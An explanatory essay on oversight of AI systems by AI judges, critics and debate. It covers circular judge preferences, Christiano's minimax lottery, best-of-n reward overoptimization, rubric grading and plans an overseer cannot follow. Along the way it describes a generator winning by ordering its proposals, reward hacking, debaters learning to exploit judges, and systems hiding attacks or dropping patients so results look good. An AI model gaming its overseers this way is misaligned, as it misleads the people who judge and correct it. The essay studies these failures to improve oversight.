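Suppose the manager prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A. If she compares A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, the final winner is A, and if she starts with A and C, it is B. The plan left out of the first comparison always wins, so whoever sets the order decides the result.

A generator that shows its plans one at a time could therefore get C approved, without making false claims about any plan, just by holding C back until she has compared the other two. But if one plan beats all the others, it wins in any order, even if her preferences among the losing plans are circular.

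A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce circles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) in a quarter of all triples, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are circular. Several studies have counted the circles that AI judges produce. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used answers to a wide range of instructions. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), a set of political science replications, the text-sorting model Jev compared every pair among 80 responses. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions.

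| Study | Judge | Share of triples that were circular |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence of summaries | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% |
| | Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% |
| | Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% |
| Xu, Ruis and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| *JEV versus LLMs* | Jev | 0.8% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |

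The last three figures aren't directly comparable with the others because that study leaves out triples in which one answer had already won both its comparisons. Those triples can't contain a circle, so excluding them raises the rate.

Eight summaries make 56 triples, so a judge can be circular on only 1 or 2% of triples overall and still contradict itself on many articles. When judges compared summaries for coherence, Gupta and Kumar found at least one circular triple on 33 to 50% of articles, depending on the judge. For fluency, one judge reached 67%. On one article, 17 of Mistral's 56 triples were circular, which is more than coin tosses would produce on average.

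Most circles probably involve outputs of similar quality. GPT-4-Turbo's rate of circles was 4.0% when the three models that wrote the answers were far apart in ability and 8.5% when they were close. Jev's winner changed with the order in 11.5% of pairs where it gave its choice a 50 to 70% probability, but in none of the 12,103 pairs where it gave more than 95%. If the plans in a circle are nearly equal, it may not matter much which one the manager gets.

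Some judges do much worse. Qian and colleagues report an average circularity rate of 44% for small open models judging how engaging a reply is. That figure probably includes pairs where the winner depended on the order in which the replies were shown. Each conversation had six replies, which make 20 triples, and at most eight of those (40%) can be circular if each pair has one winner.

Gupta and Kumar also tried to remove the circles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. For coherence, agreement with the human ranking rose for one judge, fell for another and stayed the same for two. Each change involved only one pair among the eight summarizing systems, so the test is too small to show whether such repairs help.

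A judge that avoids circles can still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, point out that a judge that made up a random ranking each time would never contradict itself within a run. They asked three small open models which homeless households should get housing first and which emergency patients a hospital should see first. Llama produced the fewest circles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable on all four, but it produced the most circles on three of them. When a model produces circles, a patient's place in the queue depends partly on how the software resolves them.

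Pokharel and colleagues also found that the share of circular triples stayed about the same as the lists grew, although it should fall under a simple Bradley–Terry model. This is weak evidence against the model, because they made the shorter lists by drawing at random from the longer ones, which keeps the expected share the same for any judge.

### Christiano's way out of a circle

Christiano has proposed a way to choose among outputs that beat one another in a circle, and the choice doesn't depend on the order of the comparisons. He treats his comparison function C(a, a′) as the payoff in a two-player game. Each player names an output, and the first wins C(a, a′) points from the second.

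If the judge's verdicts come from a score, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), both players should name the output with the highest score, just as in ordinary maximization. If the verdicts form a circle, a player who always names A will lose to an opponent who names C, and every other fixed choice can be beaten too. The only safe strategy is to choose at random, using the probabilities that make the player's worst average result as good as possible. These probabilities are the minimax solution. Swapping the two outputs only flips the sign of C, so neither player has an advantage and this worst average result is exactly zero.

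Suppose A beats B by 0.6, B beats C by 0.2, and C beats A by 0.4. In a circle of three, each plan's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. This gives 0.2 : 0.4 : 0.6, or one-sixth for A, one-third for B and one-half for C. Against an opponent who always names A, the player names B a third of the time and loses 0.6, and names C half the time and wins 0.4. The average result is zero, as it is against an opponent who always names B or always names C.

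A developer can look for this solution without listing the outputs. The generator writes two outputs, a judge compares them, and training makes the winner more likely, so in effect the generator plays against itself. Christiano says that if this process converges, it converges to the minimax solution. It might not converge, since a generator that mostly writes B could learn to write A, then C, then B again.

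At the solution, no output in the game beats the generator's mix on average. Christiano also concludes that, for any output x the generator might write, no rival y can do at least as well as x against everything else the generator might plausibly write. In the example, C beats A, but A does better than C against B. He considers this property basically enough to make him happy with an AI system's behaviour.

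Voting theorists have studied the same solution under the name maximal lotteries. They replace the judge's margin with the number of voters who prefer a to b minus the number who prefer b to a. If one option wins a majority against every other, as blue did among the five judges ranking colours, it gets all the probability. In 2023, Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a generator to do as well as possible against the strongest rival that people's preferences allow. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method leads to the same lottery, assuming that people with no preference between two outputs choose at random.

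Maura-Rivero and colleagues also tested the method on preferences that form a circle among three colours. The language model they trained this way gave each colour about a third of the time. A copy they trained with an ordinary reward model always answered "green", although nothing in the preferences favoured green.

A lottery makes sense for a chatbot whose users have different tastes, but it is less helpful to a manager who has to carry out one plan. If her preferences among three plans form a circle because she misread one of them, she would do better to reread them than to draw lots.

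The guarantee also covers only the outputs in the game. Suppose a fourth plan would beat A, B and C by a wide margin. The minimax solution gives that plan all the probability if the system can write it. But if the system never does, the probabilities stay at one-sixth, one-third and one-half, and a reader can't tell from them that a better plan exists.

### Why a longer search can find a worse winner

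A judge who reads more candidates has more chances to find a good one, but also more chances to find one that she overrates. Suppose the plans' true quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score adds an independent error of the same size. On average, half of a high score is then quality and half is error:

| Number of drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
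|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

A longer search would widen the gap between the plan's score and its true quality, but the manager would still get a better plan. True quality would fall only if the judge's errors were worse than these in some way, for example if its scores varied more for bad outputs than for good ones.

Yano and colleagues work this out for problems with correct answers. Best-of-n selection succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 ln n). The mean matters most when n is small, and the spread matters most when n is large. If correct answers (c) have the higher mean and wrong answers (w) have the larger spread, the two maximums meet at about

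n\* = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² ÷ 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²]

Adding candidates beyond roughly this number makes the chosen answer worse. The turning point is very sensitive to the spread. Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Then n\* is about 23 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.4, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2.

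With a standard deviation of 1.4 for the wrong answers, the judge still scores a correct answer above a wrong one 72% of the time, so using it to choose between two answers is better than taking the first. But as n grows, the judge's chance of choosing a correct answer falls towards zero. A developer who tested the judge only on ordinary pairs would not see this decline.

Yano and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by having reward models score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a generator, mostly in mathematics and programming. In the settings they summarize, correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some cases, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased.

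They also tested a rule for stopping early. It fits two bell curves to the scores, without knowing which answers are correct, and stops once the search has passed the estimated n\*. With the reward model most often affected, the rule improved accuracy on problems where longer searches did harm, but not on those where they helped. The rule treats the group with the higher average score as the correct answers, so it could fail with a judge that gives wrong answers higher scores on average.

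Researchers had seen the same rise and fall before. In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model, which they called the gold model, as a stand-in for human judges. They trained other reward models on its verdicts and then searched for outputs that those models scored highly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarize the result. The gold score first rose with the square root of K, a measure of how far the search had moved from what the generator normally writes, and later fell. For best-of-n selection,

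K = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.2 for eight candidates and 8.0 for 8,192.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows this decline but helps less each time. It also cites a proof that a rise followed by a fall is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. The proof's conclusion must depend on its assumptions, because Yano and colleagues show that accuracy can keep rising when correct answers have the larger spread.

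Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment to see how much more data would help. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new requests. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached for any number of answers. With the smallest type of reward model, this peak grew almost exactly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slow. The judge was again an AI model, so human judges might give a different curve.

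Their theory offers an explanation. Suppose the quality of each possible output is independent of the others and follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. M comparisons can involve at most 2M different outputs. For any output that nobody has compared, the best estimate of its quality is just the average. No method can then improve on a random choice by more than

σ√(2 ln(1 + 2M)),

even if every output in the data is a possible answer to the request. With 600 comparisons this limit is 3.8 standard deviations, and with 300,000 it is 5.2. So 500 times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

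Under the theory's assumption of independence, an output nobody has compared gets an average score, however good or bad it is. Real reward models can do better because similar texts often have similar quality. A reward model that has learned from many plans for text reminders may be able to score a new one sensibly. It would have much less relevant evidence if the system proposed written advice from specialists for the first time.

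## Can proposed alternatives, criticism or fixed standards make up for missing options?

Instead of reading more drafts, the hospital manager could ask a critic, usually another AI system, to look for a better plan than B or a flaw in B. She could also hold B to a standard that doesn't depend on which other plans exist.

### A critic who makes counterproposals

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano considers an overseer with unlimited time. She can list the possible actions and inspect the system closely enough to learn what it is capable of, so she knows what would deserve a 10 out of 10. He admits that no real overseer can do this.

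In his practical version, a critic reviews each action and can make a counterproposal. The overseer then adjusts her rating of the action according to how good the counterproposal is. Suppose the manager gives plan B 8 out of 10. The critic proposes plan C, which the manager thinks would do 3 points more good, so she lowers B to 5. Her 8 relied on a guess about other plans, and she corrected that guess after seeing C, although she learned nothing new about text reminders.

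The lower rating also changes what the generator learns. A generator that could have written C but offers B loses 3 points whenever the critic finds C, so it does better to offer C. The critic can therefore improve even plans it never reviews, as long as the generator can't predict which plans the critic will review.

A critic might write eight more drafts the same way the system wrote A and B. One of the critic's drafts will then be the best of the ten 80% of the time, and a perfect judge will switch to it. But a critic that has read B can try to improve on that plan in particular. It might point out that reminders do nothing about patients who never needed an appointment, and propose specialist advice for that reason.

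The manager also has to recognize the better plan. If the critic finds one in 60% of the cases where one exists, and she recognizes 76% of the ones it finds, she replaces B in only 46% of the cases where a better plan exists. And if training rewards the critic for every counterproposal she accepts, it may learn to write plans that only look better than B.

*Concrete approval-directed agents*, a post by Christiano on the website Arbital, sets out a related procedure in enough detail for someone to program it:

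1. A proposer suggests an action, and 99% of the time the system just carries it out.
2. The rest of the time, a challenger decides whether to object. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action.
3. If it does, a human operator gives the action +1 or −1 depending on whether it seems like a good proposal, and marks the objection in the same way. She can use other AI assistants to look for faults.
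4. The system doesn't carry out the action, whatever the marks. The proposer has to suggest a new one.

Christiano says this depends on the proposer explaining its actions nearly as well as it chooses them, and on the operator and her assistants being able to evaluate the explanations. The proposer also mustn't learn to find actions that are "ineffective but criticism-proof", such as a plan with effects spread over so many departments that no critic can show it fails. An earlier version used a less capable AI system as a filter to protect the operator. Christiano removed the filter because the more capable systems might find ways to communicate with it.

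### Debates between two given answers

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. They hoped that a false answer would be harder to defend than to expose.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews the early experiments. Short debates in 2022 didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer, when the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't see. The advantage shrank when the judge could also read the passage, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting evidence. This is mildly encouraging for the manager, because a debater who knows about plan C could tell her about it. But the judges in these experiments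 chose between answers that the experimenters had supplied.

The same is true of the largest recent test with people, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements about unfamiliar science and technology, with one true and one false statement in each pair. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each in three turns of up to 100 words. The five versions of the experiment had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

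In the basic version, judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. These percentages are consistent with 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the single-adviser group. With groups that small, 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss or the single-adviser group's 48.8%. The evidence that judges improved during the debate is stronger (p = 0.028).

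Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. When several people voted after reading the debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, but discussing the debate with one another did not improve it further.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Google's small Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, found that after a debate, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

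In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), the debaters could choose which side to take. They were more persuasive when they believed what they were arguing. That helps the judge if the debaters' beliefs are true, but a debater who believes a false answer may defend it just as well as its opponent defends the true one. The questions had no agreed answers, so the study couldn't measure the judges' accuracy.

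Neither side in any of these debates had a reason to say that both answers were poor and a third was better. The debates therefore provide some evidence about whether argument helps a judge choose correctly between two answers, but very little about whether it reveals a better third one.

### Critics of an answer the system wrote itself

In other experiments, the generator writes an answer and a critic then looks for flaws in it. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people who read AI critiques found 50% more flaws in AI-written summaries. When a summary was deliberately misleading, they spotted the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% without help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained AI critics to review computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the AI critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But AI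 critics can report problems that don't exist.

Elasky and colleagues ran a more recent test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model solved each problem and argued for its solution. The same model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

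| Solver and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic (points) | Judge checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 53% |

In the first three rows, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized what it had been told. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The gain in the first row also fell to 7.3 points when they gave the judge a simpler prompt.

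Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Further rounds of argument left 94 to 99% of verdicts unchanged in the pairings where the critic helped. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own solution couldn't replace the critic. So a hospital could probably get most of this benefit from one independent critique per plan, provided somebody checks the objections.

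The critic helped mainly by reducing how often the judge accepted wrong solutions, by 7 to 10 percentage points. But the critic had to agree or disagree with a solution, not write its own. Similarly, a critic might tell the manager that plan B relies on out-of-date phone numbers. She could then reject B, but she still wouldn't know about plan C. Elasky and colleagues chose tasks with answers that a program could check, and they leave open whether critics help as much with plans or essays.

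A critic is especially useful when the whole output is too hard to judge at once. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that makes many small decisions while analysing data. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and report only the most surprising one. The other results are missing options of a sort, and a judge who reads only the final report can't see that the system discarded them. In a debate, an opponent can narrow the dispute to that one decision until the question is simple enough for a person to judge, but only if the opponent knows or suspects that the other results exist.

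Developers can also use debate during training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trains a strong model on the verdicts of a fixed, weak judge. According to its title, this reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what the judge is meant to reward. But Carro and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

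### Standards that don't depend on the other options

A judge can also compare an output with a reference answer, or score it against a rubric, a list of what earns points. The verdict then depends on how well the judge applies the standard, and AI judges can be bad at this.

*RealMath-Eval* gave four AI judges a reference solution with marks for each step, and asked them to grade 224 answers from high-school exams. The judges were at least 2 points away from the expert's mark on 26 to 49% of the answers. Two human graders who used the same rubric on 50 of the answers were never that far apart. In its large errors, Gemini 3 Pro often gave credit for reasoning that wasn't there or overlooked gaps in the logic.

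The judges did better on solutions written by AI models, where errors of 2 points or more fell to between 13% and 43%. Judging AI-written solutions is closer to an overseer's usual task. Still, the difference suggests that a judge may apply a rubric less well to unfamiliar kinds of reasoning, which a new idea such as plan C is more likely to involve.

A rubric can also exclude good options by accident. If the hospital awards points for every extra appointment, specialist advice will score badly because it makes appointments unnecessary. Awarding points for shorter waits would be fairer to both plans.

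If nobody has a reference answer, the judge can write one. *Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 11 AI judges on 21 tasks. In ordinary marking, the judges called answers correct 11 to 22 percentage points more often than they were. Even judges that had answered a question correctly often accepted another model's wrong answer to it. Showing each judge its own answer made the quality of its marking depend much more on whether it could do the task. On MMLU Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, marking improved once the judge could answer more than half of the questions.

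Suppose a judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own, and take as invented figures that the judge is right 80% of the time and the generator 60%. If they err independently, the judge rejects a correct answer 0.2 × 0.6 = 12% of the time. Both are wrong another 8% of the time, and the judge accepts the wrong answer whenever they make the same mistake, so up to 20% of its verdicts can be wrong. A judge from the same model family as the generator may therefore be a poor choice for this method, because the two may share mistakes.

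Lin and colleagues tested only judgements of one answer at a time. In an open-ended task, the judge's own attempt could also add an option to the comparison. If the manager sketches a plan before she reads A and B, she has a third option that the system didn't choose for her.

Formal checks are stricter. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a judge can know that a proof is valid without seeing any others. It can't check whether the formal statement matches the intended question, or whether a shorter proof exists. Tests of computer code can also fail to match the intended task. Elasky and colleagues found that their debates exposed such mismatches in an existing set of programming problems.

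A standard can usually show that an output is correct or acceptable, but not that it is the best. The exception is a proof that nothing can exceed some limit. Suppose the clinics lose 350 slots a month to cancellations and plan B fills 300 of them. No system of reminders can fill more than 350, so the manager knows, without seeing any other version, that a better one could add at most 50 appointments a month. She can use this limit to decide when to stop improving the reminders. The limit doesn't apply to plan C, which doesn't rely on cancelled slots.

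### When the overseer can't follow the reasons

Suppose the system proposes calling patients in an order based on a formula with forty terms. The order may work, but neither the system nor a critic can explain why in a way the manager understands. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano in an online discussion why an overseer couldn't just give such an action a low rating. This would limit the system to actions the overseer could understand, but Dai thought AI assistants could raise that limit later.

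Christiano answered that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, so an overseer following this rule could never approve them. By the time her assistants could explain one such action, the system might have found better ones that they couldn't explain. He made the same point about an AI system that designs a particle accelerator and defends it with an inscrutable argument about physics. Anyone who refuses such designs gives up a large range of things the system could do.

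Dai's question was partly about an older idea of Christiano's. *Approval directed agents* describes a system that takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly. Christiano accepted there that such a system might not make the best decisions, because an action can have good consequences that the overseer can't foresee.

Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't base her approval of an action on having seen it work. Christiano worries that the system would learn to produce whatever looks like success. If the overseer rewards it when nobody seems to have attacked her computers, it may learn to hide attacks. The hospital's waiting list would also look shorter if the system removed every patient who didn't answer a text message.

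Dai replied that people run this risk without any AI. Someone might try many ways to protect a network, find one that only stops the alarm from going off, and use it everywhere. Christiano had already granted that an overseer who relies on what has worked before can be misled this way, even if she rates each action before seeing its results. But he thought she would lose too much performance if she ignored past success. He also found Dai's rule unclear, because every action has some consequences that we understand and others that we don't.

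How much quality the manager loses by following the rule depends on which plans she can't understand. Suppose the quality of the system's plans follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and she understands four out of eight. If her understanding is unrelated to quality, the best of her four will on average be 1.03 above the mean, compared with 1.42 for the best of all eight. If she understands only the worst four, the best of them will on average be 0.15 below the mean, and she would do better to pick one of the eight at random.

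Christiano seems right that the rule could be expensive, but a low rating still makes sense for a plan the hospital couldn't reverse. The hospital could try the forty-term formula in one clinic for a month, with someone outside the system counting how many patients doctors actually see. This trial would reveal only harm that appears in that count within the month.

### Choosing neither

A manager who has to choose between A and B will still approve B, even if both break the eighteen-week rule. If she can answer "neither" and explain that extra appointments aren't enough, her explanation gives the system a reason to check which patients need an appointment at all, which makes it more likely to produce C.

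The remedies could fit together like this:

1. Before reading any plans, the manager decides what a plan must achieve to be acceptable.
2. A critic reviews each plan once, and she checks its objections. She rejects any plan that fails her standard.
3. If both plans pass, she compares them in both orders. If neither passes, she asks for new plans that work in a different way.
4. Before approving the winner, she asks the critic for a counterproposal and compares the two. She stops when another round would probably gain less than the delay would cost.

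This sequence is inferred from separate results, and neither Carro and colleagues nor Elasky and colleagues tested it. The closest precedent is the procedure in *Concrete approval-directed agents*, where a challenge leads to a new proposal. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* follows Christiano in separating acceptability from performance. On this view, we can be happy with a model if it always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average.

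Developers could also use the "neither" verdicts in training to set the overall level of a reward model's scores, which comparisons don't determine. They could treat the acceptability standard as one more option in the Bradley–Terry model and fix its score at 0. An output with a positive score would then be more likely to meet the standard than to fail it.

The option to choose neither also creates a risk. The manager keeps asking for plans until one passes, so her test has many chances to pass a bad one. Suppose it misjudges 10% of acceptable plans and 10% of unacceptable ones. If 30% of the system's drafts are acceptable, 79% of those that pass will be acceptable. If only 3% are, that figure drops to 22%. She could raise it to 74% by wrongly passing only 1% of unacceptable plans instead of 10%. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiment reduced this kind of error the most.
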